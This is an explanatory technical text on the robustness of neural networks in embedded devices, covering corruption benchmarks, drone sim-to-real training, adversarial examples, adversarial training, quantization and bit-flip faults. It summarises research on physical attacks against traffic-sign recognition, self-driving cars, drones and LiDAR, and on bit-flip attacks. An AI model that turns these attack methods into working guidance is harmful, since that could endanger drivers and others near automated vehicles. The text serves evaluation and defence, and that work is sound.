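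For images, researchers have often used ImageNet-C, a 2019 benchmark that applies artificial noise, blur, weather effects and other corruptions to photographs. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C do the same for smaller images, with 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. The usual measure, mean corruption error, is a network's errors on each type of corruption divided by those of a reference network, then averaged across types. A score of 100% means the two networks do equally well on average.

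This measure can mislead readers who ignore accuracy on clean images. *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs* (Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) tested a compressed and further trained version of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10-C. It scored 76.7% relative to the original, or about 23% fewer errors on corrupted images. But its error on clean images fell proportionally more, from 12% to 7.3%. The new network was better overall, but the score does not show that corruption affected it less.

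### From the simulator to a real drone

*One Net to Rule Them All* (Ferede, Blaha and colleagues, 2025) trained networks to race small quadcopters through seven gates on a figure-of-eight course. The networks learned by trial and error, using reinforcement learning, instead of imitating a solver. Each trained for 100 million simulated steps of a hundredth of a second, or about 11.6 days of flight.

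Before training, the team estimated each drone's motor strength, drag and other parameters from manual flights. They trained some networks with these exact values and others with domain randomization, which varies the parameters in simulation so that the network has to control many slightly different drones. At 10% randomization, each parameter could be up to 10% above or below its estimate. They trained another network on ranges wide enough to cover both drones, one with 3-inch propellers and the other with 5-inch propellers.

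The finished networks have three layers of 64 ReLU units and ran 1,000 times a second on the drone's microcontroller. The table shows how many gates they passed in 12 seconds, with three real flights for each network and drone.

| Training | 3-inch, simulated | 3-inch, real | 5-inch, simulated | 5-inch, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 46 | 5–7 | 59–60 | 8–13 |
| 10% | 46 | 38–39 | 58 | 46–47 |
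| 20% | 43 | 35–36 | 58 | 48–49 |
| 30% | 41 | 37 | 48 | 41–42 |
| Ranges covering both drones | 42 | 31 | 53 | 46 |

The networks trained without randomization earned the highest average rewards in simulation but failed in flight, so an engineer who relied only on the simulator could have chosen them. With 10% randomization, the 3-inch drone passed just as many gates in simulation as it did without randomization, and over five times as many in reality. More randomization generally made the drones slower, because one set of weights had to suit a wider range of machines. The smaller drone passed the most gates with 10% randomization and the larger one with 20%, so designers may need real flights to find the best amount.

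The results hardly changed as the battery ran down from full to nearly empty over the three flights. But three short flights in a laboratory are limited evidence. An external camera system also supplied each drone's position, so the flights did not test the drones in poor light or with an unfamiliar view.

Randomizing the drone's mass or motor strength in the simulator also would not have prepared the network for a sensor that had reached its limit. In early tests, vibration from the propellers pushed the accelerometer beyond its range of 16 times the acceleration of gravity. The team solved this by mounting the flight computer on soft gel pads.

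### What the design-time remedies cost

Collecting more varied data takes work before deployment but need not make the finished network larger. The winning team in the sound competition first trained its networks on an additional 76,115 recordings, mostly from Korea. This improved accuracy on the development test by 3.36 percentage points for the type of network used in the baseline. More varied data can cover existing places and microphones, but nobody can record in advance how a new sensor will behave after five years of use. Accelerated ageing tests can help only if they cause the same kinds of change as normal use.

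Data augmentation, which creates extra training examples by altering existing ones, is usually cheaper. Designers can darken photographs, add noise or make a recording sound as if it came from another microphone. Six of the eleven teams that beat the baseline, including the top two, simulated other microphones. The teams differed in many other ways, so their ranking doesn't show how much the simulation helped. Augmentation works only for changes that designers can imitate realistically. Brightening every pixel, for instance, does not reproduce the glare of a low sun on a wet lens.

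Training a network with augmentation or randomization does not add to the computation the device needs to run it, provided the network stays the same size. However, a small network may lack the capacity to handle all the added conditions well. Hyatt and Lee argue that a robust network must encode more information than one that only performs well on familiar test data, so it is larger and takes more computation to train.

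A small chip has little room for this. The competition limited networks to 128 kB and 30 million multiplications per second of sound. At one multiplication per cycle, the baseline would keep an 80 MHz processor busy for 0.37 seconds of every second. A network three times as large would need 1.1 seconds to process each second of sound, so it would fall steadily behind. Most teams avoided this by training a large network and using its outputs to train a small one. The extra computation then happens before deployment, but the small network can lose some of the larger one's accuracy.

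The device can also do extra work only when conditions require it. In *Efficient Optimization of Convolutional Neural Networks for Modern Embedded High-Performance Applications*, Hotfilter (2024) raised the precision of the network's arithmetic when weather disturbed the images. This restored the original accuracy while avoiding about 45% of memory accesses. But the hardware has to support several levels of precision, and the designers have to allow enough time for the slowest one.

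### Updating devices in the field

If the remedies fail, the designers can retrain the network and replace its weights. Training on the device is difficult because it needs far more working memory than inference. One common training method stores four numbers for each weight: the weight, its gradient and two running averages. At four bytes each, the drone network's roughly 9,900 parameters would need 159 kB of RAM, plus space for the results that each layer must keep during training. The microcontroller that balanced the pendulums has less than 159 kB of RAM in total.

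Devices that adapt after deployment face problems besides memory. Pavan and colleagues note that these devices rarely have correct answers to learn from, and that engineers cannot validate the adapted model before it goes into use. A breath analyser can record new samples, but without a doctor's diagnosis it has no labels showing which ones came from patients with lung cancer.

Collecting reference data can cost more than the sensors. Engineers often calibrate cheap air-quality sensors by placing them next to an accurate instrument for at least 30 days. *A Network Calibration Approach Improves the Accuracy and Long-Term Stability*, about a New York network, explains that accuracy can fall over seasons or years. Regular recalibration could help, but its cost could cancel the savings from using cheap sensors. In *How Accurate Are Low-Cost Air Quality Sensors?*, some calibrations based on data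 from April to October 2025 no longer fitted the following winter's data, while others remained stable.

Retraining a certified device adds another difficulty, because new weights define a new function that earlier tests of accuracy and safety no longer cover. The bound on running time may still hold if the program and layer sizes stay the same, but the bound on the error does not. Hertneck and colleagues needed about 500 hours to generate the examples and test the network for their reactor controller. A manufacturer that retrains for each of 1,000 machines would have 1,000 different networks to test. Hose and colleagues avoid this by keeping the weights the same and storing a few measured parameters for each machine. The manufacturer then needs to show that the controller is safe throughout the permitted range of those parameters.

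Sending an update can also be slow. Over a radio link that carries 1,000 bits a second, the 122 kB sound network would take at least 16 minutes, and the receiver would use battery power throughout. To recover from an interrupted or faulty update, the device should keep the old network until the new one works, which doubles the storage needed for weights.

A device without a connection keeps its original weights until someone can reach it. Its designers therefore have to estimate how long those weights will remain good enough and set a date for recalibration or replacement. They can make the estimate, for example, by ageing test units and checking them against accurate instruments. For a sensor that drifts as quickly as the one in the breath analyser, the date might be only weeks after installation.

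## Why can a small change in the input change the output so much?

Fog or an ageing sensor changes a network's input in ways that people can often notice. A network may also fail on an input that looks the same as one it handles correctly. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the network give a wrong output. Researchers define "slightly" with a perturbation bound, most commonly one that allows each input number to change by at most e. For images, e is typically 8/255 of the brightness range, so each colour value can rise or fall by up to 8 of its 255 steps, which most people would hardly notice. Another bound limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

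### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start from a single weighted sum, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. To raise it as much as the bound allows, an attacker increases every input that has a positive weight by e and decreases every input that has a negative weight by e. Each input then adds e times the size of its weight, so

shift = e × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

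Suppose a sum has 1,000 inputs between 0 and 1, and each weight is 0.1 or −0.1. Changing every input by e = 0.01 in the direction that raises the sum raises it by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1. The opposite changes lower it by 1. If a classifier reports a stop sign whenever the sum is above zero, and an image of a real sign gives 0.6, the altered image gives −0.4 and the classifier misses the sign.

The shift grows with the number of inputs, even if the change to each one stays the same. With four inputs, the same weights and bound would give a shift of 0.004. A camera network with thousands of pixel values is therefore more sensitive to small input changes than a controller that reads four measurements, unless the controller's weights are much larger.

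Random noise rarely has this effect, because most of the small changes cancel out. If each of the 1,000 inputs rises or falls by 0.01 at random, the sum typically moves by about 0.03. So a tester who tries only random noise could pass a network that an attacker can easily fool.

Within each of its linear regions, a ReLU network behaves like a weighted sum, and its gradient gives the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient to alter images of handwritten digits. Their network misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Each pixel could change by a large amount, up to a quarter of the brightness range, but people could still read the digits because the originals were almost purely black and white. Training on random noise barely helped. The error rate on altered digits was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another.

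*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its altered version usually lie in different linear regions, and that the path between them crosses more regions than a path in a random direction. The network is therefore less linear in the direction of the attack than the linear explanation assumes. But the output can still rise steadily across many regions, so small changes may add up even where the network is not strictly linear.

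### Useful but fragile patterns

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that training produces weights that respond to small changes because images contain faint patterns that really do help to predict the label. Training rewards any pattern that improves accuracy, whether or not people can see it. In a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a pattern with strength f(x) in image x is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if this average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. A fragile pattern is useful but not robust.

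To test this idea, they used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each photograph slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a wrong class, then used that wrong class as its label. To a person, the new set looks mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on normal photographs with the correct labels. It got 63.3% right when they had chosen the wrong classes at random. It still got 43.7% right when they had replaced each class with the same wrong class every time, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original photographs gave 95.3%.

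This result distinguishes the two explanations, because the second network could not have learned what real cats look like from alterations that only exploited quirks in the first network's weights. Fragile patterns also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since both are likely to have learned similar patterns. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that some of these patterns may be small parts of things people do see, such as a cat's whiskers.

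Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how often this happens. They attacked one network and gave the altered images to four others, trained the same way from different random starting weights. If the other four networks' outputs hardly changed, the attack had probably exploited a quirk of the first network. They call this an adversarial bug. The last column counts attacks that changed the other networks' combined output by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes.

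| Largest change per value | Accuracy of the attacked network | Successful attacks that were bugs |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Most of the successful attacks at 1/255, the smallest size, exploited quirks (bugs), while nearly all of those at 8/255 used patterns that the other networks had also learned. These shares depend on the cutoff. If it is lowered from a tenth to a hundredth, only 23.1% of the attacks at 1/255 count as bugs.

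When Crawford and colleagues slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured images made to fool only one network, 85.7% of those images got their correct label back, compared with 4.5% of ordinary adversarial examples. A moving camera causes similar changes, so an attack on a real device probably has to use patterns that many networks share.

### What is different about embedded devices

An attacker can buy an embedded device and study it privately for as long as they like, whereas the operator of an online service might notice repeated attempts and block them. Extracting the network from the device is harder, and *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) notes that nobody has found a generally effective way to reverse-engineer commercial traffic sign recognition systems. Researchers therefore usually develop an attack on a publicly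 available network and test whether it also works on the product.

Manufacturers usually install the same weights in every unit, so an input that fools one unit will probably fool the others, although differences between their sensors may prevent this in some cases. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) shows how similarity between networks helps attacks spread. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and changing one also affects others. In an artificial task, the share of attacks that carried over to another network rose from 5% to 98% as the two networks' overlaps became more alike. A manufacturer could train a different network for each unit, but this would probably stop only attacks that exploit one network's quirks, and each network would need its own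 safety tests.

An attacker can rarely set a device's pixel values directly. A printed pattern has to work from different distances and angles, in changing light, and despite the camera's noise. But it doesn't have to be faint, and a sticker can completely change a small part of the image.

Embedded devices also make decisions repeatedly, which can weaken or strengthen an attack. Wang and colleagues found that three of the four car models they tested keep a traffic sign in memory until the car has passed it, even if the sign is in view for only one second and then hidden for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work every time the car could detect it. If there are ten independent chances and the attack works 90% of the time, it hides the sign throughout only 35% of the time. An attack that creates a false sign has to work only once, so even a 10% chance each time gives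 a 65% chance overall. Real camera frames are not independent, but repetition still makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to create a false one.

Errors in a controller's commands can also accumulate, which is why robust MPC tightens its limits. Random errors seldom all push the same way, but an attacker can choose errors that do. *Beyond Crash* (2026) demonstrates this with a vehicle that drives in front of a self-driving car and displays changing patterns. In simulation, the patterns gradually diverted the car to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes. The researchers also tried the method on a small model car.

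### Experiments on real cameras and other sensors

Early research on physical attacks focused on traffic signs. Wang and colleagues reproduced three attacks from 2018 to 2022 that use stickers to hide a sign from a detector. The original papers had reported that, on average, 51.6% of attempts worked on a network the attack was not designed for. On four commercial car models, 28 of the 30 combinations of attack, sign and car had no effect and the other two worked every time, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The team tested each combination only three times, at 5 miles an hour in a sunny rooftop car park, so the results may not hold at normal speeds or in poor light.

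*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) used light that some cameras detect but people cannot see. Outdoors, the light changed how a classifier labelled traffic signs in 70–100% of attempts, depending on the signs involved, but the researchers had first aligned it by hand using the camera's live picture. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) put printed camouflage on a 1:18-scale model car and reports success rates of 65.71–72.76% against three families of image-recognition networks. The camouflage had done better in simulation, and the researchers attribute the drop mainly to differences between simulated and real scenes.

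Attacks on drones have worked on commercial products. In *FlyTrap* (2025), a visual pattern drew three consumer drones that follow people closer than their normal distance. The attack worked on all three in real flights, although in earlier tests the most transferable pattern had carried over to other networks only 18.2% of the time. *Banshee* (2026) used sound to disturb a drone's stabilized camera. Across bench tests and flights, the tracking system switched to the wrong target in 79.1% of attempts and stopped tracking in 95.5%. *Banshee* attributes the failed attacks to noise in the surroundings rather than resistance in the drone. Sound acts on the camera's mount before the network receives an image, so a limit on how much each pixel may change does not describe this attack.

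Sensors other than cameras are vulnerable too. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) tested a ground vehicle that finds its position with LiDAR, which measures distances using laser pulses. False signals shifted the vehicle's estimated position by several metres. Adding false points worked best in simulation, but on the real vehicle the attack could add them to only 8–10 of the sensor's 32 layers, and removing real points was more effective.

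### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, a measure of how wrong the network is on its training examples. Adversarial training minimizes the average of the worst loss within the perturbation bound:

minimize over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ of loss(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], with every |δᵢ| ≤ e.

Here x is an input, y its correct label, δ the change to the input and θ the network's weights. For each group of training examples, a program searches for the changes that raise the loss most. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered examples, and repeats both steps. The search may miss the worst change, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust.

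Adversarial training moves even more computation to design time. A ten-step search needs ten gradient calculations, and the weight update needs another, so training takes about 11 times as much computation. The finished network is the same size and runs just as fast. In the break-even example, 10 hours of training would become 110, and the thousand-drone fleet would make up the time in about 13 minutes instead of 72 seconds.

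In an early test, Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the error on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's average confidence in its remaining errors was still 81.4%, so low confidence would not have identified most of them. Accuracy on unaltered digits improved slightly, but with harder images, robust networks usually lose some accuracy on the unaltered ones.

### Accuracy with and without an attack

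Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under attack. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, measures it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attack methods. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 networks from this ranking with ordinary ones. The last column includes only networks for which Bunzel found an ordinary version with exactly the same architecture.

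| Images and bound | Networks | Mean ordinary accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.92 points |
| CIFAR-10, combined change of 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 4.04 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 13.96 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 points |

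The most robust network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has a robust accuracy of 75.28% and an ordinary accuracy of 93.6%. The best ordinary network reaches 99.5%, so the robust network makes about 13 times as many mistakes when there is no attacker. Part of this gap comes from differences in architecture.

In the same test, the network closest to that 99.5% was 4.27 points below it. It combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one. A device would have to run both, so this method does add computation at run time.

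### Do small networks have room for both?

The best results come from networks far too large for a microcontroller. The most robust CIFAR-10 network, a WideResNet-94-16, has about 366 million weights and needs over 50 billion multiplications per image in its usual layout. At one multiplication per cycle, a 100 MHz processor would take almost nine minutes per image.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that PreactResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, had a robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack of 46.95% at the smallest of four perturbation sizes and 11.48% at the largest, after one standard form of adversarial training. These scores are well below the best large network's, but the training methods also differ, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from size.

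Other evidence suggests that robustness needs extra capacity. Goodfellow and colleagues enlarged their network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer for adversarial training, which multiplies the number of weights between two fully connected layers by about 44. Gorton and Lewis (2025) offer a possible reason in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained small artificial networks to store 100 features in 20 units, so the networks could represent every feature only if the features overlapped. Adversarial training reduced the overlap, but the networks then represented fewer features. A small network that has to keep its features further apart may therefore lack room for all the ones it needs. Gorton and Lewis also found signs of less overlap in robust versions of ResNet-18, although they could measure it only indirectly.

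None of these experiments tested image classifiers small enough for a typical microcontroller. This may be less of a problem for controllers with few inputs. The 9.2 kB network for the four-variable reactor, which did not have to recognize objects in thousands of pixel values, imitated its solver closely even though its designers had limited how sharply its output could change.

### Are tiny perturbations a good test of danger?

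Robust accuracy at 8/255 is arguably a poor measure of real danger. An attacker who can put a sticker on a sign has no reason to keep every pixel within 3% of its original value. The rest of the device may also correct the network's mistakes. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites research in which attacks made a detector miss its targets more than 70% of the time but had no effect on a complete driving system with tracking, planning and control. It therefore calls for closed-loop tests on real hardware.

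Some attacks still change how the whole system behaves. The same paper cites patches on the road surface that made automated lane-centring systems leave their lane before a driver could react. *Off the Rails* (2026) used recorded drives, rather than a car on the road, to test networks that plan a car's path directly from sensor data. Patches designed to work across many scenes raised one planner's rate of dangerously short times to collision from 4.9% to 22.8%, while another planner was much less affected.

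Tests with tiny perturbations are still useful for comparing networks, because they need few resources and are easy to repeat. A low score is a good reason to test the whole device, but the device may still need testing after a high score. Results from other networks can also overstate or understate an attack's effect on a device. In the traffic-sign experiments, the attack with the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars. The two other attacks, with reported rates of 18.9% and 46.1%, each had a version that hid the stop sign from one car in all three runs.

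## What happens when weights are compressed for the chip or corrupted in memory?

The failures described so far came from a network's inputs or its training, but on a real chip the weights can change too. Engineers compress the weights to save memory and time, either by storing them with fewer bits or by removing some of them. This changes many weights slightly, but it happens before the device ships, so engineers can test the result. While the deployed device is running, radiation or an attacker can also flip individual bits. A flipped bit usually changes a single weight, but the change can be enormous.

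### Rounding the weights

Quantization replaces 32-bit floating-point weights with numbers that take fewer bits, most often 8-bit integers. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, use a common uniform version, in which the permitted values are evenly spaced. With Q bits, the spacing in each layer is

step = (largest absolute weight or bias) / (2^(Q−1) − 1).

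A program divides each weight by the step, rounds the result to the nearest integer and stores that integer. The device multiplies the integer by the step to recover the weight, with a rounding error of at most half a step. If the largest weight is 0.7, four bits give a step of 0.1 and an error of up to 0.05. Eight bits give a step of 0.0055 and an error of up to 0.0028.

One unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for the whole layer. If the largest weight were 7 instead of 0.7, the four-bit step would be 1, and every weight between −0.5 and 0.5 would become zero. Some schemes limit this problem by using a separate step for each group of weights.

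Rounding errors in the weights add up in a weighted sum in the same way as small changes to the input. Suppose a sum has 1,000 input values between 0 and 1, and its largest weight is 0.1. Rounding to eight bits changes each weight by at most 0.00039, so the sum can shift by at most 0.39. The usual shift is below 0.01 because some weights are rounded up and others down. With four bits, the limit is 7.1 and the usual shift is up to about 0.13. But the rounding errors are the same for every input, so an input whose values are large where the errors are positive and small elsewhere shifts the sum much more than usual.

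### Training with rounded weights, and pruning

The simplest method, post-training quantization, rounds the weights of a finished network. Quantization-aware training rounds them during training, so the network can adjust. As *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) explains, the rounding applies only to the forward pass, which calculates the output. The training program updates a precise copy of each weight, because most updates are much smaller than a rounding step and would otherwise be lost. Rounding is a step function, so its true gradient is zero almost everywhere, and programs usually ignore the rounding when they calculate the gradient.

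*Quantized Neural Networks* (Hubara, Courbariaux and colleagues, 2016) trained networks with single-bit weights. Its recurrent networks, which process sequences, were about as accurate with 4 bits as with 32.

Pruning removes the weights that matter least. Setting individual weights to zero saves time only if the hardware can skip zeros. Removing whole units or filters leaves a smaller ordinary network, which runs faster on any chip. However, Julian and colleagues judged that pruning would not save enough time in their collision-avoidance network.

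Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024), in *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, combined both methods. Their network labels every pixel of a driving image as road, vegetation, sky and so on. The score in the table measures how much the network's regions overlap with the correct ones.

| Version | Parameters | Memory | Operations per image | Overlap score |
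|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 32-bit | 31.14 million | 118.77 MB | 34.60 billion | 94.67% |
| Pruned, 32-bit | 0.31 million | 1.24 MB | 8.49 billion | 94.48% |
| Original, 8-bit | 31.14 million | 29.70 MB | 34.60 billion | 94.44% |
| Pruned, 8-bit | 0.31 million | 0.31 MB | 8.49 billion | 94.39% |

The compressed network uses less than 0.3% of the original memory, and its score drops by only 0.28 percentage points. That score alone gives no reason to keep the larger network.

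### The same accuracy with different decisions

Quantization can change a network's decisions without changing its accuracy. Suppose a network classifies 950 of 1,000 test images correctly. After quantization, it gets 20 of those wrong but gets 20 of the images it had previously misclassified right. Its accuracy is still 95%, but at least 40 decisions have changed.

Labels change near the boundaries between classes. If rounding shifts the difference between the top two scores by 0.03, it cannot change the label of an image whose top scores differ by 2, but it can if they differ by 0.02. A difference of 0.05 may shrink to 0.02, which leaves the label unchanged but makes it easier for an attacker to change. Most test images may be far from any boundary, but many states in the collision-avoidance table were close to one.

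For a controller that imitates MPC, rounding adds to the command error and can push it past the permitted limit.

### Do fewer bits always mean less robustness?

Removing bits does not always make a network less robust, as Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) show in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* For example, if 5/16 (0.3125) is rounded to the nearest permitted fraction, with ties rounded up, it becomes 3/8 (0.375) with three binary digits after the point, 1/4 (0.25) with two, and 1/2 (0.5) with one. A network that raises an alarm above 0.3 would correctly raise it with three digits or one, but not with two.

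They then tested a network that reads handwritten digits, with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and 10 outputs. For each image, they checked every combination of pixel changes where each pixel could change by one or two of its 255 brightness steps. An image counts as robust if the network classifies it correctly and no permitted change alters the result. The table covers the 244 images for which all the checks finished in time. The last column is calculated from the percentages.

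| Bits | Correct | Robust | Correct but open to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 69.7% | 9 images |
| 7 | 91.8% | 86.5% | 13 images |
| 8 | 92.2% | 88.9% | 8 images |
| 9 | 94.3% | 91.4% | 7 images |
| 10 | 95.5% | 91.4% | 10 images |
| No quantization | 94.7% | 91.4% | 8 images |

Accuracy exceeds 90% with seven bits, but robust accuracy requires nine to do so. A designer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have chosen too few bits. Most of the drop in robust accuracy at six bits, however, comes from images the network misclassifies even without an attack. The number of correctly classified images that are vulnerable to attack does not rise steadily as bits are removed, although the counts are too small to reveal a slight trend. Some images were robust with seven bits but not with nine or ten.

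Giacobbe and colleagues also tested whether results from checking the unquantized network held for the quantized one. Those results were wrong for 28.3% of images at six bits, 8.2% at seven and 0.8% at ten. Proof methods therefore have to account for the chip's exact integer arithmetic.

A second network predicted students' mathematics scores from personal information, including gender. Its average error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points at every precision from six to ten bits. But the largest possible difference between its predictions for two students who were identical except for gender grew by almost 50% with coarser rounding, from 15 points at ten bits to 22 at six.

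Some networks fail suddenly when their weights are stored in fewer than a certain number of bits. Equilibrium networks repeat a calculation until the result stops changing, which makes them attractive for controllers with stability guarantees. In a simplified example, one unit repeatedly replaces z with 0.95z + 1 and settles at z = 20. If the weights are rounded to multiples of 1/7, as with four bits and a largest weight of 1, then 0.95 becomes 1, and z grows by 1 at each repetition and never settles. With five bits, the weight becomes 14/15, and z settles at 15, a quarter below the correct value.

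*Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (Li, Leong and Chaffey, 2026) found such a threshold in networks trained on handwritten digits. After ordinary quantization, the networks settled with five or more bits but not with three or four. A single calculation on the weight changes predicted where the threshold would fall. With quantization-aware training, the networks also settled with four bits.

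A compressed network can also perform better than the original if it gets further training, as with the compressed ResNet-50 that made fewer errors on corrupted images. Engineers therefore cannot infer a network's robustness from its number of bits, and have to test the exact version they will install.

### Two bit flips

A soft error is a temporary hardware fault that corrupts stored data without damaging the circuit. Neutrons from cosmic rays and alpha particles from impurities in the chip can cause soft errors. The affected memory cell holds the wrong value until the device overwrites it, so a corrupted weight can affect every inference until the device reloads its weights.

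The damage from a flipped bit depends first on the number format. Chips normally store signed 8-bit integers in two's complement, which gives the top bit a value of −128 and the others values of 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The number 85 is 01010101, or 64 + 16 + 4 + 1. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, flipping the top bit turns it into 11010101, which is 85 − 128 = −43. If each integer step represents 0.01, the weight changes from 0.85 to −0.43. No single flip can change this weight by more than 1.28, because every other bit has a smaller value.

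A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 bits for the fraction. For ordinary positive numbers, the value is

(1 + fraction) × 2^(E − 127),

where E is the number in the exponent bits. For 0.5, the fraction is 0 and E is 126, or 01111110. If the top exponent bit flips, E becomes 11111110, or 254, and the value becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. In the next layer, this weight outweighs everything else unless the input it multiplies is zero.

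The same flip in a weight of 1.5 sets every exponent bit to one. The format reserves this pattern for infinity and "not a number" (NaN), and 1.5 becomes NaN. Almost any sum or product that includes NaN is also NaN, so the fault can spread through the rest of the network. A weight of 2.5 already has a one in the top exponent position, so the flip makes it almost zero. This effectively removes one weight from the network, which usually matters much less. A flip in the lowest bit of the fraction changes 0.5 by only 0.00000006.

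### Bit faults in an embedded driving network

Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues measured how such flips affect their driving network. They divided its parameters into 100 groups, such as the weights or the biases of one layer. In software, they flipped one bit at a time, 1,550 times per group and 155,000 times in total, and ran the damaged network on ten test images after each flip. They recorded the share of pixels whose class changed. After a first round across all 32 bits, they concentrated on the top 12 because flips in the lower bits had little effect.

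In the 32-bit network, flips of the top exponent bit did the most damage. The most sensitive parameters were the scale factors in batch normalization, a step that rescales the values between layers. Many of these factors are between 1 and 2, so flipping that bit turns them into NaN. Large increases in positive biases also caused many errors. Making negative biases more negative often did no harm, because the unit's input became strongly negative and the ReLU replaced it with zero.

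The effect of a flip also depends on where it occurs in the network. The network first shrinks the image and then enlarges it, with direct connections from the early layers to the late ones. Flips in layers near the input or output were the most likely to affect the result. The middle layers hold most of the parameters but contribute little to the result, so flips there usually had no effect unless they produced a NaN.

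A bit flip in the final layer can change a large part of the image. The layer has one bias for each of six classes, all smaller than 1 in magnitude. Flipping the top exponent bit of a positive bias makes it huge, so the network assigns every pixel to that class. If the class normally covers 45% of the pixels, the other 55% change. The same flip in a negative bias makes its class disappear, so a class that normally covers 4% of the pixels changes only that 4%. The average predicted change over the six biases is 37% of pixels. The experiment gave 34%, because the random flips did not hit all six equally often.

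In the 8-bit network, no parameter can become infinite or NaN, and bit flips in the weights had little effect outside the first layer. The biases were still sensitive to them because the software stores biases as 32-bit integers.

At every precision, a single bit flip did more damage on average to the pruned network than to the original. But the pruned network has only a hundredth as many bits. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues assume 20 flips per billion hours for every million bits. At that rate, the original 8-bit network, with about 249 million bits, would average one flip every 23 years, and the pruned one would average one every 2,300 years. Pruning therefore reduces the number of harmful flips unless it makes each flip a hundred times as likely to do harm. The same researchers also cite a much higher estimate, a 10% chance of at least one flip in a month for a network with more than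 10 million parameters.

A manufacturer has to consider flips across all its devices. At one flip every 23 years each, a million of the unpruned networks running day and night would have about 120 flips a day.

### Activation functions with an upper limit

ReLU's output has no upper limit, whereas a sigmoid keeps a unit's output between 0 and 1, so even a corrupted weight of 10^38 cannot raise it above 1. A hard sigmoid does almost the same with three straight lines, which take less computation.

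In a second study, *Designing DNNs for a trade-off between robustness and processing performance*, Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024) trained the driving network with each of these functions. The weighted score in the table gives rare classes more influence.

| Activation | Overlap score, original | Overlap score, pruned 8-bit | Weighted score, pruned 8-bit | Parameters after pruning |
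|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 94.71% | 94.47% | 88.37% | 0.32 million |
| Sigmoid | 93.32% | 90.67% | 80.96% | 1.38 million |
| Hard sigmoid | 92.02% | 91.80% | 80.72% | 1.47 million |

Both bounded activation functions reduced the share of pixels that changed after a bit flip, before and after compression. The hard sigmoid network was the most robust before pruning. The sigmoid network had the lowest average error rate after pruning, but pruning had removed a smaller share of its computation, so part of this advantage may come from its spare capacity.

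The limits do not stop NaN values. In the middle layers of the pruned networks with limited functions, almost all the remaining errors came from flips in parameters between 1 and 2.

This protection reduces the damage from an event that most cars may never experience, but it lowers the weighted score by more than seven percentage points on every drive. The sigmoid was also slow, because the accelerator on the test board could not calculate it and the ordinary processor had to do so instead. It therefore used the most energy per image, even though it drew the least power. The hard sigmoid was nearly as fast as ReLU, so its main drawback is lower accuracy.

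### Why the biases matter most in quantized networks

Other networks have sensitive biases too, as the driving network does. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) compared biases with weights in six image and sound networks. The researchers flipped one random bit at a time and measured the squared change in the network's scores, averaged over 200 trials for each group of parameters. This average was 65 to 12,000 times as large for the median group of 32-bit biases as for the median group of 8-bit weights.

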